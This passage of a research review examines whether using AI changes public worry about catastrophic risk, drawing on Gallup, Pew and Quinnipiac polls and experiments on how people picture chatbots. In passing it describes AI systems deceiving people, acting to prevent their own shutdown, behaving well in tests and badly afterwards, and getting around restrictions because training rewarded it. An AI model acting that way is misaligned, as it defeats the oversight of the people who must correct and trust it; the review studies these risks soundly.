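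That study varied the warnings, and everyone in it used chatbots. Several other teams have varied what people read. Researchers at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more afraid of them, though participants were still much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which one group read a packet of "Doomsday" articles about severe, large-scale risks, while others read about chatbots or recommendation systems described in more or less human terms.

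Researchers have asked people about catastrophe after having them read something, but have asked those who were given an AI tool to use only about AI in general. No published experiment appears to have assigned people to use a 2025 or 2026 model, or an agent, and then asked them specifically about mass death, loss of control or extinction, and no panel study appears to have done this over months. Haslberger and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that some people both use AI and read about its effects. For catastrophic risk, that would show whether having just used a chatbot makes people take an expert's warning more or less seriously.

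### Less worried, for good reasons or bad

All four experiments measured attitudes, and where they touched on catastrophe at all, they measured perceived danger and not how well people understood it.

The 10-point drop somewhat supports the view that daily use misleads people. If participants were thinking of extinction or loss of control, a few office tasks gave them no good reason to worry less about either. But the statement they rated was too vague to show whether they were.

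Defenders of the older findings can also cite this result as support, although it seems at first to contradict those findings because using the technology did change people's answers. If an opinion about the fate of humanity shifts after someone spends half an hour using the technology for paperwork, it looks about as unstable as the grades that Dutch respondents gave to carbon storage.

These experiments offer less support for the view that daily use helps people understand the dangers of AI. The closest evidence comes from Schmidt and colleagues, who found that participants had a more critical and realistic idea of a chatbot's abilities after a short conversation with it. Participants also feared the chatbot less. But the study concerned a single chatbot, not the dangers of more capable systems.

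The largest experiment nearly collected the evidence needed for all three positions. Its participants gave thoughtful written answers to a question about AI and jobs, even at the end of a long survey. If the researchers had also asked them to explain how AI might threaten humanity, they could have checked whether those who had used ChatGPT described the danger better or worse than those who hadn't.

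## Surveys of whether people who use AI more worry less

Surveys can reach people the experiments missed, including those who have used AI every day for years and those who use the latest models. But researchers didn't assign these people to use AI, so if daily users worry less than other people, they may have worried less before they started.

Pollsters can look for a link between use and worry by comparing people within a country, comparing countries, or following one country over time. The 2026 results seem contradictory. In the United States and Canada, daily users worry less than everyone else. But several countries with many daily users are among the most worried, and Americans are as concerned about AI as they were in 2023, although far more of them now use it.

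### Daily, occasional and never

In September 2026 Gallup published results from the first 37 countries in a survey it is running with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, but that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people per country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

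The figures by frequency of use come from a Russian news report, *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026). They are the percentages of adults aware of AI who said AI worried them.

| | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI | Everyone aware of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% | 64% |

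Press reports give different figures for how many people use AI every day. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) gives a median of 43% across the 37 countries. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Singapore had the highest share of daily users, and Begeek reports only 46% there, 35% in China and 29% in Canada. Antipov gives 43% as the share who had *ever* used AI, and the regional averages in the same article imply that about 19% used it daily.

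Among Americans, 68% of daily AI users worry, compared with 80% of less frequent users. Headlines instead compared daily users with all Americans, 74% of whom worry, which understates the difference because the total includes the daily users. If the American sample split evenly into three groups, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between any two of them. The 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users is therefore probably real, but the 6-point gap between daily users and people who have never used AI may not be. In Canada, daily users are clearly less worried than both other groups.

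In the United States, occasional users of AI seem to worry more than people who have never tried it, which is not what we would expect if using AI steadily calmed people. American users as a whole are no calmer than non-users. Of all Americans aware of AI, 74% were worried, as were 74% of those who had never used it, so the figure for those who had used it must also be about 74%. In Canada, users are somewhat calmer than non-users. If between 20% and 40% of the sample had never used AI, about 61% to 63% of users were worried, compared with 69% of non-users.

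The American pattern is what one would expect if trying AI sorted people by how comfortable they are with it, without changing how much they worry. People who try a chatbot might start out as worried as anyone else. If those who feel at ease with it then use it every day, and the others use it only when they have to, daily users would be calmer than average and occasional users more worried, but the two groups together would be as worried as before. Alternatively, the first few uses might alarm people and regular use might reassure them. One round of interviews isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

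People who have never used AI are a mixed group too. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. People who avoid chatbots over privacy were already worried, but those who aren't interested may hardly worry about AI at all. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, so the divide between users and non-users won't disappear soon.

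AI use is much more closely linked to trust than to worry. Among Americans who used AI daily, 45% said they trusted it completely or to a large extent to give accurate information, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of people who used it less often and 8% of those who never had. At least 13% of daily users must have both trusted AI's answers and been worried, since 45% trusted them and 68% were worried. People can check many of a chatbot's answers, so it would be reasonable for experience to change how much they trust them, but it gives them much less reason to change their minds about where AI is heading.

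Gallup doesn't claim that using AI reduces worry. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist there, told Gault that causality was "the biggest unanswered question," because experience with AI might make people more comfortable with it, or comfortable people might be more willing to use it.

### The "Paradox of the Worried West"

Gallup uses this name for the combination of heavy use and widespread worry in seven rich Western countries. The United States has the highest share of worried people of all 37 countries, at 74%, followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). According to Antipov, an average of 29% of people in these seven countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30.

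This looks like a paradox because daily users within a country tend to worry less, so one might expect countries with more of them to worry less as well. But there is no contradiction. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each of two imaginary countries:

| | Daily users who worry | Others who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 280 of 400 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 76% |
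| Country B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 39% |
| Both countries together | 310 of 500 (62%) | 840 of 1,500 (56%) | 57.5% |

In both countries, the share of people who worry is 10 points lower among daily users than among other people. Yet country A has four times as many daily users as country B, and almost twice the share of people who worry. A pollster who pooled all 2,000 interviews would conclude that daily users worry more, because most of them live in country A, where both groups are more likely to worry. Even if daily use causes the 10-point difference and everyone in country A started using AI daily, 70% of them would still worry.

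The real differences in AI use between countries are too small to have much effect on national levels of worry. Daily use is 12 points higher in the seven Western countries than elsewhere. If daily use made people 15 points less likely to worry, which is the gap between Canadians who use AI daily and those who never have, the extra users would lower the share of worried people in a country by less than 2 points, so most of the difference in worry between countries must have other causes.

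National income could raise both AI use and worry without either affecting the other. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that, in Ipsos polling, people in every surveyed country with an income per head below $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, while the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway were among the most cautious. A possible explanation it mentions is that poorer countries may expect AI to help them leapfrog ahead, whereas richer ones expect it to displace workers. People in richer countries probably also find it easier to get and use AI.

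Singapore doesn't fit this pattern. It is rich and has the highest daily use, but Begeek reports that 77% of people there who know about AI think it will help the country, compared with 36% in the United States. A high rate of use is therefore a poor predictor of how people in a country feel about AI.

A country's general mood may matter as well. Egypt and Palestine were the only places besides the United States where more people felt negatively about AI than positively. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people already living with a lot of stress might feel some of it about AI too. If so, an anxious person in any country might worry about AI whether or not they used it.

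It is also too early to call the worry Western. Diego-Rosell told Gault that it appeared to be "a uniquely Western phenomenon", but had not yet seen results for Germany, France, India, Australia or Malaysia. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used a separate set of surveys from 2024 to compare how people in 29 countries felt about job losses, driverless cars and operations by robots. People in the Philippines were the most concerned about all three.

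Differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in those attitudes, and differences between people in the same country explained the rest. Knowing which country someone lives in is therefore a poor guide to how worried they are. National figures can still differ widely. On a yes-or-no question where opinion divides about evenly, countries would account for about 6% of the variation if their results were typically 12 points above or below the average.

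### Use and concern over time

Concern about AI and use of it have both risen in the United States since 2021, but at different times. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and Gottfried and colleagues report the share who use ChatGPT.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Use ChatGPT |
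|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Nearly all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when few people had tried ChatGPT. Personal experience could have caused the 14-point rise only if more than three-quarters of the 18% who had used it became more concerned as a result. People were much more likely reacting to what they heard about AI. Since then, the share using ChatGPT has more than doubled and concern has hardly changed.

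Pew changed the wording of both questions during this period. In 2021 it defined AI for respondents and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In 2026 it changed its ChatGPT question in the same way as its question about chatbots, so the latest increase in use may be larger than the survey figures show. Neither change explains why concern stayed flat after 2023.

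The flat trend doesn't prove that using AI has no effect on concern. If ChatGPT made each new user 10 points less likely to be concerned, the 26-point rise in use since 2023 would have lowered the national figure by only 2.6 points. A little alarming news over the same period could easily have cancelled that out. Gault describes months in which company insiders told Americans that AI could end all life on Earth, along with a constant stream of stories about AI "breaking containment". Begeek adds mass layoffs, fewer entry-level jobs and cases of psychosis linked to AI.

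Another regular survey, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), shows a different trend. The share of respondents who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. AI use went up throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the fall and the rise. Over the last two of those years, the share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, but Gallup didn't test what they knew.

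The two surveys also offered different answer options. In Gallup's, 52% chose the middle option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In Pew's, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Roser compared five US surveys based on random samples and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five, despite differences in wording. So it is safe to say that Americans lean negative about AI, but a change of a few points is much harder to interpret.

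Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the worldwide share of people who think AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who say these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. Getting more out of AI doesn't necessarily make people less nervous about it.

### Young adults

Americans under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society. The table combines data on chatbot use and the expected effects of AI from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) with levels of concern from Pew Research Center.

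| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 and 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 and 2026 | Expect AI to be bad for society, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55%, 66% | 39%, 55% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 41%, 61% | 47%, 51% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 25%, 42% | 56%, 47% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 12%, 23% | 59%, 59% | 35% |

Chatbot use can't by itself explain why the youngest adults are so negative about AI. People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as under-30s do, and slightly more of them use one daily (34%, compared with 31%), but they are 9 points less likely to expect AI to harm society.

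The changes since 2024 are equally hard to explain by use. Chatbot use went up in every age group, but concern rose by 16 points among under-30s, fell by 9 among people aged 50 to 64 and stayed the same among the oldest. Under-30s also aren't the most negative on every question. People over 65, who use chatbots least, are slightly more likely than under-30s to be more concerned than excited. When asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people over 65 say they aren't sure, compared with 8% of under-30s, which is one reason so few of the older group expect it to be bad.

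Young adults have reasons to be negative about AI that have little to do with catastrophe. The share of them who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. People aged 30 to 64 expect job losses about as often, and those aged 65 and over somewhat less often (63%), but people at the start of their careers will live with the consequences for longer. Under-30s are also nearly as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity (20%) as to say chatbots help it (25%), whereas over-50s are clearly more likely to say chatbots help. Some of this may come from experience. A student who has stopped writing their own first drafts has learned about a real effect of AI, but not about how AI might escape human control.

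### What statistical adjustment can't remove

Age also affects any comparison between users and non-users. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that older people, women, people with less education and those who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. If these groups also use AI less, part of any raw gap in worry between users and non-users comes from these differences rather than from using AI. Researchers can adjust for this with a regression, a statistical method that in effect compares users with non-users of the same age, sex and education.

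Adjusting for age doesn't always narrow the gap between users and non-users. On Pew's question about society, young people are both the heaviest users and the most negative, so adjusting for age would make users look less negative relative to non-users. On whether people are more concerned than excited, over-65s are the most concerned and use chatbots least, so the adjustment could make users look more concerned relative to non-users.

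Controlling for demographic traits, however many, does not remove self-selection. Imagine 1,000 people of the same age, sex and education. Half of them like new gadgets, and 60% of this half worry about AI. The other half distrust gadgets, and 80% of them worry. Suppose that 60% of those who like gadgets and 20% of the others use AI daily, and that using it has no effect on anyone's worry. Then 260 of the 400 daily users (65%) worry, compared with 440 of the other 600 people (73%). A regression that controlled for age, sex and education would leave this 8-point gap unchanged, because these traits are the same for everyone. The surveys of nanotechnology had the same weakness.

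Researchers could also adjust for how much people like or trust technology, but this would help only if that attitude came before they used AI. If using a chatbot makes people trust AI, and that trust makes them worry less, then comparing users and non-users with equal trust would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. Pollsters who ask about use, trust and worry in the same interview can't tell which came first.

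The randomised experiments avoid this problem. In the largest, agreement that AI is a serious threat to humanity fell by 10 points after a short session with ChatGPT. This makes it plausible that using AI accounts for part of the 12-point gap between daily and less frequent users in the United States. The size of that part is unknown, because the experiment took place in another country, with an older model and a different question.

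### Concern about human survival

Most of these surveys ask about worry in general, which covers jobs, privacy and fake videos as well as catastrophe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll released on September 30, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all.

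Roser reasonably takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be very concerned that it "could potentially" happen. The question also prompts respondents to think about the risk. When Anthropic's interviewer asked Claude users what they feared from AI, only 6.7% mentioned existential risk. These were different people answering a different kind of question, but the contrast suggests that many Americans who express concern about human survival don't often think about it unprompted.

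The same poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose human misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 12% gave no opinion. People may find misuse easier to imagine because they already know that some humans want to hurt others, whereas to worry about loss of control they have to believe that a machine could end up with harmful goals. People who use AI agents are the most likely to see a machine do something nobody asked for, so it would be useful to know whether they answer differently from everyone else.

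Concern about survival is partly separate from people's general view of AI. In the same poll, 34% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 7% must hold both views, and the true figure is probably higher. Quinnipiac University also found that the share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March, despite recent warnings about rogue agents. The warnings may have made people more afraid of an AI catastrophe without changing what they expected from AI day to day, but one measurement of concern about survival can't show whether it rose.

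Questions about general worry over AI don't measure worry about catastrophic risk, even when the percentages match. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Business Times' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were worried about the increased use of AI, but many of them may have been thinking of their jobs.

The survival figures cover all adults, but combined with Pew's finding that 49% use chatbots, they set a minimum for concern among users. Even if all non-users were concerned, they would account for only 51 of the 73 percentage points. The other 22 would have to come from users, so at least 45% of chatbot users are concerned about human survival. The same arithmetic sets no minimum for daily users, who make up 24% of adults, because the 25% of Americans who aren't concerned could include all of them.

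## What users infer about how AI works and how it could fail

Someone who tells a pollster that AI could threaten human survival may be picturing a robot army, a terrorist using a chatbot or a system that nobody can switch off. The scenario they find believable depends on how they think AI works, and polls about worry don't measure that.

Other studies have asked people what AI reminds them of, how a chatbot produces an answer and what could go wrong when someone relies on it. People repeatedly describe AI as a search engine, a text predictor, an obedient tool or a partner with something like a mind, and many probably switch between these views. All four capture something true about today's chatbots, but they lead to very different conclusions about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

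*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Pew's survey, reports that US adults now think of chatbots more often than anything else when they hear the word "AI". Images and videos came to mind first for 7%, and search engines for 3%. These answers show which system people start from when they reason about AI, but not how they think it works. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT, for example, may treat it as a better Google or as a friend.

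### Looking up the answer

People most often believe that chatbots look up their answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) is an academic's analysis of a poll of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. When asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the option the poll counted as correct, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next.

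*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found similar beliefs among women who used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. They often assumed the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI, and 9% of them compared it to a search engine. One person said AI worked like Google, except that it picked one answer as the best instead of leaving the user to compare several.

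This is partly right, because many chatbots can search the web and base their answers on what they find. But the underlying model generates text from patterns learned in training.

People who think a chatbot only retrieves documents will find it hard to see why AI companies worry about it helping novices make biological weapons, since a novice could find the same information in a good library. But a model that can work out why a particular experiment failed offers help that no stored document contains. Loss of control will make even less sense to people who think of a chatbot as a database, because a database has no goals that money or computers could help it achieve.

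The same poll asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% knew that they learn from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Of the beliefs in the poll, the one about rules may mislead people most about loss of control, because the experts' argument begins with training that produces goals the developers did not intend. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the rules will assume that an AI could have bad goals only if a programmer put them there, and that another programmer could find and delete the faulty line.

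### Predicting the next word

People who know that a chatbot predicts words may wrongly conclude that something so mechanical could never pursue a goal. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls ideas like "just autocomplete" folk theories, informal explanations that mistake one real feature of a system for the whole.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to estimate how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers then train it further on example instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. This second stage changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not simply add a removable filter. Finally, a company builds the model into a product, which can treat some of the model's text as commands.

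Suppose an agent has to book a flight. The model predicts some text, which the product treats as an instruction to open an airline's website. The product then adds the page's contents to the model's input, and the model predicts the next instruction. Each step is a prediction, but as Lin points out, the loop as a whole can make decisions. Similarly, a chess program picks one move at a time but can still follow a plan that beats its opponent.

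So "it only predicts words" is a poor reason to rule out a system that pursues a goal in a harmful way, though it isn't a reason to expect one either. Lin is just as critical of people who treat fluent text as evidence that a model has beliefs or desires.

This is a problem for quizzes that test public understanding. A respondent who says that chatbots guess the next word gets full marks, but might use that fact to dismiss the whole argument about loss of control. Another, who wrongly thinks chatbots consult a database, might have watched an agent work through a long task and have a better idea of what such systems can do.

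### A tool in somebody's hands

Many people compare AI to a tool. The metaphors in *From tools to thieves* include calculators, Swiss Army knives and a car engine that gives more the more you put into it. People who see AI this way tend to think the results depend on who uses it.

The picture of AI as a tool works fairly well for misuse, because people understand that a useful object can be dangerous in the wrong hands. This may help explain why more people in the Quinnipiac poll worried about misuse than about autonomous agents. But the picture can hide what is new about the danger, because most tools need a skilled user, whereas AI could supply some of the skill needed to make a biological weapon.

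Thinking of AI as a tool is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of it. A hammer does nothing after its owner puts it down, so someone who thinks of AI as a hammer will expect to be able to stop it whenever they like. They will probably think the main way to make AI safe is to keep it away from bad people, but that would do nothing about a system that escaped the control of well-meaning developers. AI agents are less like tools than chatbots are, because users give them a task and leave. These studies were mostly about chatbots, so they provide little evidence on whether people who use agents stop thinking of AI as a tool.

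### Something like a person

Users also describe chatbots in human terms. In a March 2025 survey of people who used language models, Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, found that 40% said the model they used most acted as if it understood them at least some of the time. The survey also found that 22% said it seemed to express empathy and 7% said it seemed to respond jealously. About half thought the models they used were smarter than themselves. Saying that a chatbot *acts* as if it understands is a fair description of its behaviour, so these figures don't show how many users believe it has a mind.

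What people hear about AI can quite easily strengthen such beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

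People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected how people felt about the models and how much they trusted them, but not which mental capacities they thought the models had. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, produced the same pattern. In that experiment, people who had watched the machine video, which explained how the models work, were also less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

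Someone who thinks of AI as a person can easily imagine it turning on humanity, but tends to imagine human reasons, such as hatred, resentment or a wish for freedom. The experts' argument requires only a system that has the wrong goal and protects its ability to pursue it. A user watching for malice may find a friendly chatbot reassuring. Another user, who is sure that machines feel nothing, may reject the argument, also assuming that an AI would need a motive like hatred.

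Picturing AI as a person does help people understand one part of the loss-of-control pathway, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Most people have met someone who works harder when the boss is in the room, but they wouldn't expect a tool such as a search engine to act differently when it is being tested.

Experience may make people less likely to think that AI acts of its own accord. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp and colleagues on how people interpret nonsensical answers. Heavy users and people with a background in computer science saw them as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting of its own accord, found this uncanny, and became more afraid of AI in general.

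Experienced users are surely right to call a nonsensical answer an error. But the habit of calling all odd behavior an error could mislead them later. An agent that gets around a restriction because doing so was rewarded in training is doing what it was trained to do, not malfunctioning like a chatbot that produces gibberish. A novice who found this behavior alarming would be closer to the truth, though for the wrong reason.

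### Expecting AI to choose as people would

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people can predict what AI will do. In January 2025 they asked 300 US adults to make nine decisions about small sums of money, held as tokens. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, if it made the same decisions on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the real answer, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

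| Decision | What people chose | What they predicted AI would choose | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperate with a stranger when betraying them always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

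The average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 if the average prediction matches the human average and 1 if it matches the AI's. For giving tokens to a stranger, the average prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, so the score is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 17.3), or 0.20. That was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

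Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. If someone gave away 10 tokens more than average, they predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. Generous people also expected a generous AI in a problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just remembering an earlier answer.

Heavy users, defined as people who used AI at least two days a week, did not make more accurate predictions than other people. Nor did people who paid for AI or had used GPT-4o. Heavy users may have projected their own choices onto the AI slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are also consistent with a real reduction in projection of up to 0.16, compared with a typical effect of about 0.4, so experience may help somewhat.

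Two days a week is also a low threshold, and few people ask a chatbot to split money with strangers, so someone might use AI for hours a day without ever seeing it make this kind of choice. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o is now old and had to answer without working through the problem first. Predictions were closer to some of the choices made by other models the researchers tested. The table is therefore weak evidence of how wrong people would be about a current model. People's tendency to expect AI to share their preferences is more likely to have lasted, because it didn't depend on what the AI chose.

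He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices. These participants projected their own choices onto each other at least as strongly as people had onto AI, but their predictions were much more accurate. Because people are mostly like one another, assuming that others are like oneself works fairly well for predicting people but poorly for predicting AI.

Earlier research had found a similar problem with judging AI's abilities. In a 2024 study that He and colleagues describe, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan had people predict how a human or a language model would do at one task from how it had done at another. People predicted well for humans but badly for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found in the same year that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. The models in both studies are out of date, as are many of their failures,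 but the studies still show how people judge AI. The experiment with GPT-4o extends the problem to predicting what AI will choose.

That second question matters most for loss of control. A person who would never break into a computer to finish a piece of work may assume that an AI wouldn't either. The experiment suggests this, but dividing up a few cents is very different from breaking into a computer, and nobody has tested the assumption directly.

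He and colleagues also show mathematically how such a mistake could make better AI harmful. Suppose someone has no time to study a decision, and guessing would give them an average loss of 1. If they let an AI decide, their loss is the square of the gap between its choice and the one that would suit them. The gap is 2.1, but they believe it is half that. They expect the AI to give them a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, so they guess instead.

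The developers then improve the AI, and the gap shrinks to 1.9. The user now expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.90, and hands the decision over. The true loss is 1.9², or 3.61, so the improvement has left the user much worse off. This result describes a hypothetical user. But if real people also underestimate how far AI's choices differ from theirs, they could give agents access to money and computers as soon as the agents seem good enough, which may be too early.

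### Failures people see and failures they miss

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which failures people know about. In August 2025, 960 US adults each read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Most of the scenarios came from real incidents, and they covered 12 types of failure, from invented facts to malicious use. Half the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

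Of the answers about what could go wrong, 27% mentioned invented facts and 28% mentioned output that was poor in some other way. Few participants thought of malicious use, companies collecting data improperly, or companies failing to explain what their models can't do. So people mostly named failures that a user can find by reading the AI's output, and rarely ones that begin with the developer. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios may have made malicious use harder to think of, because in most of them participants had to imagine that they were the user.

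Before showing the scenarios, the researchers asked for opinions of AI's impact, and 43% of the answers were entirely positive. The most common worries were job losses (13%), damage to the environment (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). In response to the scenarios, participants raised a much wider range of worries, including injury, legal trouble and financial loss.

Participants inferred these consequences from the setting much more than from the type of failure. In one scenario, Waso says that no African country's name begins with K. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with an allergy. Both are failures of common sense, but participants foresaw false beliefs in the first case and bodily injury in the second. They named much the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure.

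Thinking about the setting first is sensible for everyday matters such as dinner, but it doesn't help much with catastrophic risk. To follow the argument about loss of control, people have to take something that goes wrong in a harmless setting, such as a system learning to please its raters, and ask what the same process would do in a far more powerful system. People who start from the setting have little basis for judging this, because they have never seen the setting in which the catastrophe would happen. The survey couldn't test whether they can make this inference, since none of its 24 scenarios involved loss of control.

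The survey also provides limited evidence on how experience with AI relates to the failures people name. Of the participants, 93% used AI, and 57% of those users considered themselves proficient, which the survey defined as using AI in advanced, efficient and often creative ways. Both casual and proficient users had overwhelmingly positive opinions of AI's abilities and impact, whereas most non-users were negative about both. But the main results compare casual and proficient users only on their opinions and past experiences, and don't show which group named more failures. Non-users brought up improper data collection more often than users did, perhaps because it was their reason for avoiding AI, but there were only about 60 non-users.

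Users can miss even visible failures. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot answers, each with one manipulative answer and one neutral one. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial bias and intrusive personal questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or considered them normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment.

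The study had too few participants to show how common this is. Users could learn more about how training goes wrong from flattery than from any other everyday failure, but these participants had a neutral answer to compare it with, which users at home don't have. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. Shi and colleagues point out that manipulation can emerge from training without anyone planning it. People who see AI as a tool that does what its makers want will find that hard to imagine.

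### More accurate or only more confident?

The August 2025 poll offers the simplest comparison between users and everyone else. According to *How do people think AI works?*, 27% of regular users knew that chatbots predict words, compared with 28% of all adults, and 44% of regular users thought they used a database, compared with 45%. Users were no more likely than non-users to know that AI can make things up (49% and 52%, a gap that could be due to chance). But the question was about the word "hallucination", and chatbots invent facts so often that many users must have seen it happen without knowing the term.

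Frequent users were more likely than non-users to say, correctly, that AI is trained on huge amounts of text. But so were graduates and young adults, who also tend to use AI more, and the analysis doesn't separate these influences. Reading about AI is a more likely explanation than using it, because asking a chatbot for recipes seems unlikely to teach anyone where its abilities came from.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 18% of US adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, which is more than a third of those who use them. Only 8% of adults used chatbots and lacked confidence. Most of the confident users are probably right about their ability, since people can use a chatbot well without knowing how it works. Their confidence becomes a problem if they think being good with a chatbot qualifies them to judge what a more powerful system would do.

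There is some evidence that people who have used AI know more about what it can do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the extreme risks of AI. The pollsters asked which of 16 things AI could already do. Just under half of respondents knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. The 24% with high scores and the 61% with middling scores used AI about as much as the public as a whole, but the 15% with low scores were somewhat more likely never to have used it.

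Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Daily users answered more like low scorers, with 39% of each group supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 46% among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

The scores are a biased measure of understanding. Two of the questions were about deception and resisting shutdown, so people who already thought AI was dangerous had an advantage. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about most of the benefits, which suggests that some of them weren't very engaged with the survey. Low engagement can't fully explain the results, because the gap between high and low scorers was 31 points for extinction and at most 17 for any benefit of superhuman AI.

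Some of the self-described experts may not have answered carefully either. More than half the people who said they worked in AI supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have backed both. Daily users who share the opinions of low scorers may still know about the dangers and think the benefits are worth it.

Even so, the results, like the rest of the evidence, suggest that using AI is a poor substitute for knowing about it. People who use AI more tend to be more confident and to trust it more, but they seem no better at explaining how it produces an answer or predicting what it will choose. Li and colleagues cite another study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to see its benefits.

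These studies do not show that using AI makes people's mental models worse. Apart from the small difference over data collection, they give no sign that heavy users understand less than others. None of them followed the same people as their use of AI increased, most defined frequent use loosely, and all the data on this question come from 2025 or earlier, before agents were common.

### Where experts disagree too

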